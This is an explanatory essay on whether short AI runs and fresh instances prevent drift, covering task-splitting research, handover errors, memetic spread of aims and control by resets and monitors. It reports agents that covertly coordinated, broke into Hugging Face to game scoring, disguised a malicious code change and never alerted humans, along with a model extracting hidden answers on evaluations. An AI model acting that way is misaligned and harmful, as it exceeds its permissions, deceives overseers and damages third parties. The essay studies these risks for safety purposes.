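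Adding more levels to the tree also allows more detail and discussion. Ought expected a five-level tree to judge many more claims reliably than a two-level one, and hoped eventually to judge claims about whole collections of books. But each added step is another chance for judges to make a mistake. Ought's two-level trees had about four steps each. If judges correctly pass a sound step 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a true claim gets through four steps 81% of the time. A five-level tree that branches in threes has 121 steps, and a true claim would get through all of them only 0.2% of the time. To raise that to 90%, judges would have to pass each sound step about 99.9% of the time. That may be possible, since smaller steps may be easier to judge and several judges can check each one. But accuracy per step has to rise very quickly as levels are added, or the deeper tree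 will be less reliable.

The simplest reply, and probably the most convincing, is to make the pieces longer. A worker with a day can absorb far more than one with ten minutes, and it can connect the parts of its piece without relying on notes. But longer runs give up some of the safety that the short runs were supposed to provide.

### From human workers to AI workers

We can't infer much from the experiments with people about how many minutes an AI instance needs. Many relay players failed because of the catching up they had to do, but a model can read ten pages in seconds, so catching up may take a tiny part of its run. It also starts with broad knowledge of programming, mathematics and many other subjects, and doesn't get bored with reading other people's notes. Developers can train it to write good notes. For a model, context size may be a more useful limit than time.

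Some tasks that are hard to divide among people may not need dividing. A translator often can't explain why one phrase sounds right and another doesn't, so that judgement is hard to break into smaller questions. But a model can translate a whole page in a short run, using knowledge it never has to put into words.

An operator can also copy a model from a saved state, which nobody can do with a person. To answer the meeting objection, the operator could save the context of the instance that read about the mites, start a copy from it twenty hours later and ask about the new finding. Each run would still be short, but the saved state could carry over faults as well as knowledge, as with Shulman's emulations.

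Poor results with people are stronger evidence about AI when they come from the task rather than from the workers' limits. If a worker's notes leave out the clues that a reviewer is being ironic, a faster and better-read successor can't recover them from the notes. Likewise, if two papers about the same beehives go to different workers, even a more capable worker who sees only one paper can't tell that they overlap.

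Copies of one model can all make the same mistake, so their agreement may be less reassuring than agreement between people. The film-review judges often disagreed, which made the results unreliable but also meant that a sceptical judge could catch a false claim that others believed. The human judges presumably also tried to answer honestly, so even a successful experiment with them couldn't show that the method would work with an instance trying to get a false claim past its supervisor.

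## How well do AI systems perform when the work is split among them?

Splitting a job among AI instances can make the result much better or much worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of work. The best teams scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial research, but every kind of team scored at least 39% lower on a planning game. Across all the tasks and teams, the average effect was almost zero.

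### Book summaries and science questions

In an early attempt at OpenAI, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which were too long for it to read at once. The model summarised small sections, then summarised those summaries, until one summary covered the book. The project, whose researchers included Paul Christiano, borrowed an idea from IDA. People judged the model's work on the large task with help from models trained on its smaller parts, so they could do it quickly without having read the book. The summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of the books.

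Ought later turned to science questions with a workflow it called *Iterated Decomposition* (2023). A developer starts with the task almost undivided, compares the model's answers with known good ones, and traces each failure to the subtask that caused it. The developer then decides how to split or change that subtask and tries again. Splitting the work helped mainly by letting the model make better use of long texts.

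### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle about as finely as possible. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so twenty disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that had to produce the whole solution in one run did well up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

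Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh instance of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each instance received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position for the next instance to use. No instance received any earlier moves, so it could not develop the pattern of repeating old mistakes that Sinha and colleagues had found in long runs.

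Several instances answered each step separately, and the system accepted a move once it led every other move by k votes. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were signs of faulty reasoning. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

The effect of voting is easy to calculate. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and every wrong vote is for the same wrong move, which is the worst case. For every series of votes that ends with the right move k ahead, there is a mirror image in which the wrong move wins. The two series differ only in the k extra votes, because the others cancel out. The odds in favour of the right move are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, and the chance that a step comes out right is

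1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If the model is right 99% of the time, a lead of three gives odds of 970,299 to 1 that a step is correct. With more than a million steps, at least one error is still likely.

| Lead needed to win | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right | Expected number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.1 million |
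| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | 4.3 million |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes about a third more votes in total and turns a likely failure into a near-certain success. A task a hundred times as long would need a lead only one vote larger.

A lead of three gives the system a 95% chance of a perfect run if the model errs on fewer than about one step in 275. GPT-4.1 mini erred less often than that in trials, so the researchers chose a lead of three. The system then completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

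By the same arithmetic, very small pieces work better. If each instance made 1,000 moves at a time with 99% accuracy per move, it would get the whole series right only about once in 23,000 attempts, and voting would take too many attempts to be practical. This calculation somewhat understates how well long runs would do, because it assumes that an agent never notices and corrects its own mistakes.

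### Shared mistakes and a known split

Voting works only if different instances make different mistakes. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, GPT-4.1 mini got no step wrong in both. But on the full puzzle, with long and badly formatted answers included, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than chance would explain. Discarding those answers removed some of these shared errors, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

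A single bad step can ruin the calculation. Suppose that on one of the million steps, the model chooses the same wrong move 60% of the time. If a move needs a three-vote lead to win, the right move wins 23% of the time. Requiring a four-vote lead lowers this to 16%, because a larger lead makes the model's more frequent choice more likely to win, even when that choice is wrong. With a four-vote lead, this one step cuts the chance of a perfect run from 98.9% to about 16%. To make shared mistakes less likely, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for different voters or using different models.

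The researchers also knew in advance how to split the puzzle. Each step was one move, and every instance received a strategy that solves the whole puzzle, because the researchers wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan rather than come up with one. They note that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle. For the report on pesticides and bees, nobody knows the correct steps in advance.

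Votes on the bee report would also be hard to count. It is easy to tell whether two instances chose the same move, but they can write equally good notes on a field study without sharing a sentence. Another model could judge whether the notes agree, but it would make mistakes too. Meyerson and colleagues have tried a more general version in which some instances propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals. It gave promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but people have known how to split that task for centuries.

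### Research teams that spend more

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial system that decides for itself how to split up a research task. A lead agent plans the research, starts three to five sub-agents in parallel and combines their findings. On Anthropic's internal tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. In one test, the task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the search among sub-agents, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

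The team also used far more computing power. Anthropic's single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90% gain may therefore come from using more tokens, and Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem. However, a single agent can't always make good use of more tokens. The lead agent saves its plan outside its context because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens, and a lone researcher would reach that limit much sooner.

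Early versions of Anthropic's system had trouble dividing the work well. Some lead agents started fifty sub-agents for a simple question. Others gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", which led one sub-agent to look into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic had to teach the lead agent to give every sub-agent a goal, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. It also recommends letting sub-agents save long results as files and return only a reference, much like Ought's pointers, so that details don't get lost when agents relay them.

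In mid-2025, Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for teams of AI agents, because it has fewer parts that agents can work on at the same time and agents weren't yet good at coordinating while they worked.

### The same budget for one agent and for a team

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the benefit of splitting work from that of using more computing power. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing power, so each team member had less computing power than an agent working alone. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives average scores out of 100 for a single agent and two kinds of team. In one kind, the workers had no contact with each other and the system simply joined their answers. In the other, an orchestrator divided the work and checked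 the results.

| Task | One agent | Workers with no contact | Workers with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Finding information across web pages | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Teams whose members discussed the task with each other scored 35 points at web research and 66 at office tasks, slightly better than a single agent on both.

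The records of individual runs help explain the extremes. To assess a merger, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, then other sources, and didn't get far with any of them. A team assigned the news, the filings and the effects on the business to different workers, and the orchestrator combined their findings. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall, which took three turns. A team had one worker research the recipe and another check the inventory, which everyone could already see, while a third did the only step that mattered. Across all the tasks, teams with an orchestrator took an average of 28 turns, compared with seven for a single agent on the same budget.

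Checking seems to matter. Kim and colleagues report that errors were amplified 17.2 times among workers with no contact and 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. The share of tasks that failed was 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Their best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent is already good at the task. Once one agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding others tends to help little or make performance worse. If this holds for newer models, splitting the work will stop helping on many tasks where it used to help. Anthropic instead expects groups to become more important for improving performance once individual agents are capable enough. Both could be right, because a stronger model needs less help with the same task, but people soon give it harder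 ones.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in web research teams. With models from all three companies, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This result favors operators who would prefer a small, well-understood model as the orchestrator, the role that runs longest. But with the OpenAI and Google models, both kinds of mixed team did worse than a team of only strong models.

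These tasks were short, with an average budget of only 4,800 tokens. A single agent can easily remember its first turn after seven turns, so fresh contexts gave little benefit. Over forty hours, one agent would fill its context many times, and the results might be different. The bug-fixing and command-line scores are also imprecise. Each model and type of team attempted only twenty tasks of each kind, so a difference of one or two points in those scores means very little.

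### Passing on answers without the working

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of fresh starts. It describes a system for everyday requests such as updating a set of slides from Wikipedia. The system splits a request into as many as six subtasks and does them one after another. Later subtasks receive the submitted answers and files from earlier ones, but not the full record of searches, tool results and failed attempts behind those answers. At the end, the system combines the results, checks them against the original request and tries to repair any faults.

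Requests with one subtask took 21 minutes on average, and those with five took 117 minutes. That is a little over 20 minutes per subtask, which would fit within a half-hour limit.

The researchers then switched off the splitting, the final check or both. All four versions used the same model, GLM-5.2, on the same 104 requests.

| Version | Average score out of 100 | Average time | Requests that scored zero |
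|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided, no final check | 77.1 | 28 minutes | 9 |
| Split, no final check | 80.4 | 38 minutes | 3 |
| Undivided, with final check | 80.4 | 30 minutes | 2 |
| Split, with final check | 82.1 | 54 minutes | 5 |

Splitting the work raised the score by 3.3 points. Over 104 requests, that equals three or four going from zero to full marks, so chance could account for some of it. Adding a final check to an undivided run gave the same improvement and took about a fifth of the extra time. Using both raised the score by five points, less than the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they prevent some of the same failures. On 12 requests, the simplest version scored higher than the full one.

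The final check can catch a failed subtask in time to repair it. In one request, the user wanted changes to a presentation about the language of flowers, including a new picture and a comparison of Eastern and Western meanings. The first subtask collected the text and the picture, but the second crashed before it could edit the slides. The final check showed that the presentation was missing, and the repair step produced it.

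Even so, the check passed at least 37 imperfect results. It passed 95 of the 104 results at the first attempt, but only 58 earned full marks from the separate model that scored them.

The experiment is a limited test of fresh starts because the undivided runs lasted only 28 minutes on average, so many of them would have finished within a half-hour limit. They also had some protection against long contexts because every version summarised older material when the context was nearly full.

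### Which kinds of work gain?

Splitting work helps most when the pieces don't depend on each other and together are too much for one agent to get through in sequence. Searching for hundreds of board members and reading the field studies for the bee report are both examples. Programming has benefited less, and performance has often dropped a lot on work in which every step changes the situation for the next.

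The Towers of Hanoi result seems to contradict this, since each move depends on the one before. The task differs from Minecraft partly in what the workers had to pass on. The position of twenty disks fits into a short message, so a new instance has all the information it needs, and each instance made a complete move instead of part of one. Meyerson and colleagues also paid for at least three answers per move, while the Minecraft teams had to share one agent's budget. Step-by-step work can therefore be split successfully if someone can describe the current state briefly and exactly, which is much harder to do for a half-debugged program.

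Adding workers also helps only up to a point. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams of agents built software applications, the number of tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight and then rose, while the total kept rising throughout. Token use doesn't measure quality, but Kim and colleagues found a similar limit in performance. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, did best with seven members and got worse with nine. Eighty instances that each read a few studies and return a page don't have to talk to one another, so they could avoid most of the extra token use, though the orchestrator would still have to read eighty pages.

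None of these experiments measured safety. Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny tasks should make AI safer, because operators can restrict and audit what each instance sees, separate instances have less chance to collude, and small models can do most of the work. The argument is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, and an instance that moves one disk has nothing to gain by misbehaving. A system designed for performance may also lack basic protections. The current version of OneDayAgent can run commands and passes files from one subtask to the next, all in a workspace that isn't isolated. A harmful instruction left in those files would lower the system's score only if it also spoiled the finished product.

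## Can the group drift even if every instance is brief?

Ending an instance clears only its context. If it wrote something false in a shared file, the next instance can read that at the start of its half hour and treat it as true. A group of instances can therefore drift even when no single one runs long enough to drift by itself.

### What outlasts an instance

In the report on pesticides and bees, later instances read the notes and shared files of earlier ones as background. The orchestrator's plan has a wider effect because it sets the task of every later instance, including those that never open a note. Instances can also read messages long after the sender has ended. The draft carries choices forward too, since the instance that edits the fourth chapter has to fit it to the first three. Some products keep acting even if no one reads them. For example, if an instance schedules a script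 to run every morning, the script will run until someone removes it.

The weights also outlast every instance. If a developer later trains a new model on records of the work, every instance of that model can pick up a habit that began in one job.

### One wrong line in a handover note

Suppose a client wants to know whether a pesticide harms bees. The first instance writes a handover note that begins "Goal: show that the pesticide harms bees". Each of the next 99 instances reads the latest note, works for half an hour and copies the goal into its own note. The twentieth leaves out a study that found no effect, because that result doesn't serve the goal. The sixtieth looks for stronger wording, and the hundredth writes a confident summary. Every instance has followed its instructions, and a test for drift during any one run would find none.

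If each of the 99 later instances had an independent 1% chance of comparing the note with the client's request and correcting it, the error would survive them all with probability

0.99^99 ≈ 37%.

If each instance independently has a 5% chance of catching a slip, the chance that a hundred instances all miss it is about 0.6%, so even an unreliable check helps a lot when repeated. But copies of one model may all overlook the same slip, and then adding more copies would not help.

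Repeating the client's exact words at the top of every context would fix this error, but it would do less against a mistaken interpretation. If the first instance had noted that the client "mainly cares about harm", nothing in the original request would contradict that note, and nobody could ask that instance where it got the idea. Some models would probably recover, as GPT-5.1 did after inheriting a drifted run in Menon and colleagues' experiment.

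### Learning on the job

A group can also acquire new aims by learning from its work. Before release, a developer chooses what a model learns from and can remove training tasks that reward cheating. With continual learning, the model keeps learning from whatever work its users give it, and users rarely choose that work for its effect on the model's character. Similarly, lawyers who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and writers whose pay depends on clicks may drift towards whatever attracts attention. Some work rewards deception directly. In 2026, for example, Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI.

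Nobody can predict well how far such lessons will spread. Training a model to do one bad thing sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

An operator can reduce the risk by limiting the memory, for example by allowing two pages of notes per project or deleting everything after a week. The system then stays closer to the one the developer tested, but it loses knowledge, such as a note that a beekeeper had treated the hives for mites. Short notes can also still be dangerous, since one sentence about what the client "really" wants can do more damage than ten pages of bee counts.

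If learning changes the model's weights, a developer could give the model a little training in good character every day before redeploying it. This works only if the character training has a stronger effect than everything else the model learns that day.

### Conclusions that later instances inherit

An agent that reconsiders its plans might also reconsider its values. Until recently, any conclusions it reached about them disappeared with its context, but an instance with persistent memory can save its conclusions for other instances.

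One way this could happen is what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls "value systematization", in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, much as a person might start from everyday morality and become a utilitarian. The result can be admirable, such as concern for animals, or monstrous, such as a plan to end all suffering by killing everyone. So an operator has reason to watch this kind of reflection, but not necessarily to forbid it.

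Short runs limit how far one instance can take such a line of thought, but a shared file lets the next one continue it. In the bee report, three instances might each take one small step, perhaps in a minute or two. The first notes that the main readers will be people who protect bees, the second infers that the report's purpose is to protect bees, and the third decides that the best wording is whatever most alarms the regulator.

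If the group stores its memory as readable text, a supervisor can find the step that went wrong and delete it. Nobody can currently do this reliably when the memory is stored as changes to the model's weights. But text leaves out skills that are hard to put into words, and Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, has argued that the hardest research may require learning in the weights. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent whose personality and experience are all in a few files could start copies of itself elsewhere using another model, without stealing any weights.

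### Why influence-seeking aims might spread

Researchers use the term "memetic spread" for goals or values passing from one instance to others. An early form depends on people to pass them along. Adele Lopez has described chatbot "spiral personas" that encourage users to bring them back in new chats and to share the prompts that produce them. A shared memory would let instances spread goals or values without human help.

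Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety, argues that aims involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread. An instance that wants influence next year has a reason to pass that aim to later instances, because they could keep working towards it, while an instance that cares only about its page of notes has no reason to change what later instances want. Even if aims involving long-term influence are rare at first, they could become common because the instances that hold them try to pass them on. Mallen adds that most such aims are dangerous.

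A half-hour limit doesn't remove this motive and may strengthen it, because an instance with a long-term goal can then achieve that goal only through others.

How fast an aim spreads depends on how many new instances each holder passes it to. Suppose an operator starts 1,000 instances a day and one of the first day's instances has the aim. If each holder passes it to an average of 1.5 instances the next day, there will be about 58 holders after ten days. If the average is 0.8, the expected number after ten days is 0.1, and the aim has probably died out. Nobody has measured this average for real systems. The known cases of language models trying to influence other models' training involve personas that value their own survival or replication, which supports Mallen. But people may notice those cases because they are dramatic and miss duller habits, such as a handy way of naming files, that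 can spread because they are useful.

### Restarting from a tested state

Operators could also restart instances from a state they have already tested, as Shulman proposed for brain emulations. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by researchers at Forethought, examines this idea over a much longer period, considering whether an institution run by AI could keep the same goals for millions of years. Digital copying can preserve a description of those goals almost perfectly. Keeping the AI systems' values stable is harder, because the systems must learn new facts to do their work. If their values are mixed up with everything else they know, as human values seem to be, learning may change those values.

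The researchers suggest frequent resets for work that needs little background. For a hard decision, the institution could start a completely reset copy and tell it only what it needs to judge the case. That briefing could be slanted, so the institution could brief several copies in different ways, let some comment on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the answer. Systems that need long experience would keep it, but other systems with less context would supervise and retest them.

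A reset loses whatever the instance has learned, and an instance that gets its memory back needs new tests, as Shulman's second snapshot did. Developers could test it with an invented memory, but it is hard to invent months of events that led to one another as real ones do. They could instead keep testing the system with its real memory as that memory grows, but this would be expensive.

The Forethought researchers also propose majority votes to correct random drift. As with the Towers of Hanoi moves, a vote gives little protection if the copies all go wrong in the same way. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes AI that can do everything a person can, and enough time to work out how to give it the right goals, so it doesn't settle how well any of this would work with today's models. Under those assumptions, the researchers think such an institution could probably eliminate any internal drift it wanted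 to. They also warn that this could be disastrous, because the same methods would preserve badly chosen values. A very cautious institution might even forbid any reasoning that could change its values, and so end progress in philosophy.

### Would newcomers object?

Fresh instances might protect a group by noticing when older ones have gone wrong. In *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, an employee of the European AI Office, writing in a personal capacity, uses this idea to argue against the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book claims that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. He imagines billions of copies of an AI that is about as clever and decent as some of his friends, running at a hundred times human speed. Together they would count as a superintelligence. To prevent drift, no copy would run for more than twenty years of its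 own experience, and most would run for less than one. Each older copy would have a younger one watching it.

The younger copies are useful only if the problem comes from what the older ones have been through. A flaw in the weights affects every copy. The author concedes that AI systems also have strange weaknesses, and that a single message might corrupt every copy that reads it. He suggests giving each copy slightly different filters, and software that rewords what it reads, so that more copies notice a problem than succumb to it. He thinks this is fairly likely to work, but says that relying on it would still be deeply irresponsible.

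In the bee report, a fresh instance that has read only the client's request can't tell whether an older instance had good reason to leave out a study. If it reads all the old notes to find out, it may adopt the mistakes in them. The Forethought researchers accept that supervisors with little context will misjudge some actions, but hope they can still stop the catastrophic ones. That seems reasonable for an order to delete a database, but it's harder to notice that a report has become slightly more one-sided with every run.

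### When every piece looks harmless

A group can do harm even if no instance drifts, because the instances may not know what their work is for. Suppose a pesticide company wants to punish the beekeepers who complained about it. One instance lists the names on public complaints, another looks up when each beekeeper's licence comes up for renewal, and a third drafts a polite letter that raises concerns about hygiene. Any of them might refuse if it knew the plan, but each sees only an ordinary office task.

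Isolating instances makes it harder for them to conspire, and it also deprives them of the information they would need to object. An operator could tell each instance the purpose of the whole job, but the operator may be the person with the bad purpose, and an orchestrator with a bad aim can lie. A monitor that reads all the pieces together has a better chance of recognizing a bad purpose, but it must take in all forty hours of work. The system therefore depends again on something with a very large context, although the monitor needs no power to act beyond raising an alarm.

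Tests of a single instance also may not show how a group would behave. A reader who replied to the European AI Office employee pointed out that a civilisation of human-level systems differs in many ways from one such system. Such a civilisation might, for instance, build a much more powerful AI with bad aims, as the reader thinks humans are likely to do.

### The agents that were supposed to work alone

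In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but they all shared a service that supplied software packages. Some agents discovered they could leave text there for others to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents got into parts of its production systems.

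Most of the agents had no grand aim. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from this group. Agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. They soon worked out the secret codes that counted as correct answers, but they believed that the scoring system would also check the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, there was no such check, and the codes they already had would have been enough to pass.

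The agents passed this false belief on much as the wrong goal was passed on in the bee report. About ten hours after starting the board, its founder met a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder gave this successor a file of findings and told it that the scoring was strict. The successor went on to direct hundreds of agents. In a random sample of thirty agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

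Messages on the board also survived when an agent's working environment reset and erased its recent memory. One agent found messages it had evidently written but could not remember sending.

Clearing the shared memory didn't stop the behaviour. On 6 July, after an earlier break-in, OpenAI replaced the package service, which erased the messages on a previous board. Agents had a new board running two days later. The model behind most of the activity had been in training while earlier boards existed, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some use of improvised channels. Some of these channels began innocently, when an agent left a note as external memory and another agent found it. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. If so, the habit was in the model's weights, and restarting the same model with an empty memory would not have removed it.

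### What newcomers and reviewers did

Newcomers put up little resistance. METR found that agents who discovered the board during the attack joined in very quickly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one explained its decision to join with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part. A search of about 1,300 records found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

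Objections from other agents could still work. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The incident also tests the argument for fresh instances under very unfavorable conditions, because the newcomers weren't there to supervise anyone, about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, and many had the same kind of impossible task and the same reason to cheat.

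Separate reviewers look more promising. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the model that reviews risky actions in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI had also run the test without its usual safeguards. The tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT.

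But a reviewer that reads too much of the group's reasoning may adopt it. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records and found that it often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analysis suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

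The messages were hard to supervise even though they were text, because most were terse strings that made little sense to a reader who didn't know what the sender had been doing. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, METR's small team used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to have models read the material, and still expected to have missed some errors. Operators who rely on readable memory for supervision therefore have to budget for reading it.

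### Would shorter runs have helped?

The incident shows that supposedly isolated agents can form a group, but many of the agents ran for several days, so it was not a test of brief runs. METR couldn't publish their exact budgets, which OpenAI treats as confidential.

OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. This is some evidence for keeping runs short, but a longer run also gives an agent more time to come across the board. The published figures don't show whether the risk per hour rose.

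A half-hour limit might have prevented this board. According to METR, its founder discovered that it could write to the package service and concluded seven hours later that its own task was impossible. It asked other agents for help only after that. Once the board existed, contributing to it took much less time. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand others. An instance with thirty minutes could have read the board, added a finding and left the rest to its successors.

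Agents near the end of their runs were also useful to the group, which counts against short runs. Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of whoever tried them, so the main coordinator had long-running agents recruit others with little budget left, who had less to lose. Several of these agents agreed, and some also set up scripts to report back to the board after their runs ended. If every instance has only half an hour, such volunteers may be easy to find.

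## What does the restriction cost, and would developers keep to it?

An operator who ends every run after half an hour pays for extra machine time and may lose some work altogether. Researchers have measured part of the extra time but hardly any of the lost work.

### What the operator pays

Each new instance has to read its instructions and its predecessors' notes, then write notes of its own. In Ought's programming relay, some people spent whole turns catching up. For AI systems, the closest figure comes from Anthropic, whose teams of research agents use nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. That figure overstates the overhead of handovers, because many of the extra tokens are used for more searching.

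Checking takes time too. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, splitting everyday requests and checking the results raised the average time from 28 to 54 minutes. The time people spend checking is harder to estimate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments at OpenAI can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. With short runs, a supervisor has more pieces to check, though each is smaller.

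A fresh instance is also less familiar with the project than one that has spent thirty hours on the bee report. No published experiment seems to have measured how much time that familiarity saves.

Instances that keep nothing also can't learn on the job. Suppose the third instance discovers that a journal's website returns blank pages unless the instance waits ten seconds between downloads. If nobody passes this on, each later instance will lose a few minutes rediscovering it. If the orchestrator puts every such tip into every context, the handovers get slower. Nobody has measured how much this slows the work in practice either.

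The restriction's biggest drawback may be that short runs can't do some tasks at all. The long-running model that OpenAI temporarily withdrew had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A chain of half-hour instances might have disproved it too, but nobody has reported trying. If such a chain couldn't, giving it more machine time wouldn't help.

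Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences that matter, but if they do, creating and ending thousands of instances could also be morally wrong. One idea is to treat each instance as a temporary copy of a lasting self and let it pass on what it has learned before it ends. But that would restore the carry-over between instances that the strategy tries to limit.

### How long should a run be?

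Suppose a job needs forty hours of useful work and each run also takes ten minutes of handover. If every run does an hour of useful work, the forty handovers take 6 hours and 40 minutes, adding about 17% to the working time. If every run does only ten minutes of useful work, the 240 handovers take another forty hours, doubling it.

Drift is a reason to keep runs short despite this cost. Take the simple model from earlier, in which an agent drifts at a constant rate and each new instance starts clean. If the hourly rate is r, a run of T hours contains about rT²/2 hours of drifted work. Suppose each of those hours does damage worth c hours of machine time, and each handover takes h hours. The extra cost per hour of useful work is then

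h/T + crT/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2h / (cr)).

The table gives the extra cost of the forty-hour job in hours of machine time, assuming a ten-minute handover, a drift rate of 0.001 per hour and c = 100.

| Useful work per run | Handovers | Damage from drift | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40.0 | 0.3 | 40.3 |
| 30 minutes | 13.3 | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| 1 hour | 6.7 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
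| 2 hours | 3.3 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| 8 hours | 0.8 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| 40 hours | 0.2 | 78.9 | 79.1 |

The best run length here is about an hour and fifty minutes, and any length from one to three hours adds at most an hour and a half to the total loss. But the result depends heavily on c, the loss from each drifted hour, measured in hours of machine time. If drifted work is merely useless, c is 1 and the best run lasts about 18 hours. Half-hour runs are best only if a drifted hour does damage worth about 1,300 hours of machine time, so anyone arguing for them has to assume that drift can do serious harm.

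The best run length is shorter when handovers are quicker. A model that reads its notes in seconds might need only one minute for a handover, and with c = 100 the best length then falls to about 35 minutes.

If the risk rises during a run, very short runs may be unnecessary. With the rising rate used earlier (0.000002 times the hours elapsed), a ten-minute handover and c = 100, the best run lasts about 14 hours, because there is almost no risk in the first few hours. A steeper rise would make the best run shorter. Nobody has published measurements of how the risk changes in agents doing real work over several days.

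The formula leaves out harms that take only a moment, and it assumes that notes don't carry drift from one instance to the next. If they do, the operator has the overhead of all the handovers and gets little of the benefit.

### The cost rises as models improve

A half-hour limit barely reduces what a model can do if the model can't make good use of a longer run. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at about two hours and seventeen minutes of human work. If GPT-5 worked four times as fast as a person, a task of that length would take it about 34 minutes, so the limit would hardly have restricted it.

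A time limit would hold back newer models more. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the task length in METR's original chart doubled every four months, and an update in November 2026 found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. If the time horizon had kept doubling at that rate after GPT-5's release in August 2025, it would have reached about 31 hours by November 2026. At that extrapolated level, a half-hour limit would hold each instance to about a fifteenth of the task length it could otherwise manage.

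Time horizons this long have become difficult to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The resulting time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. In September, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days, which is too short for any task that would take an agent several weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's November results under a title that describes abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

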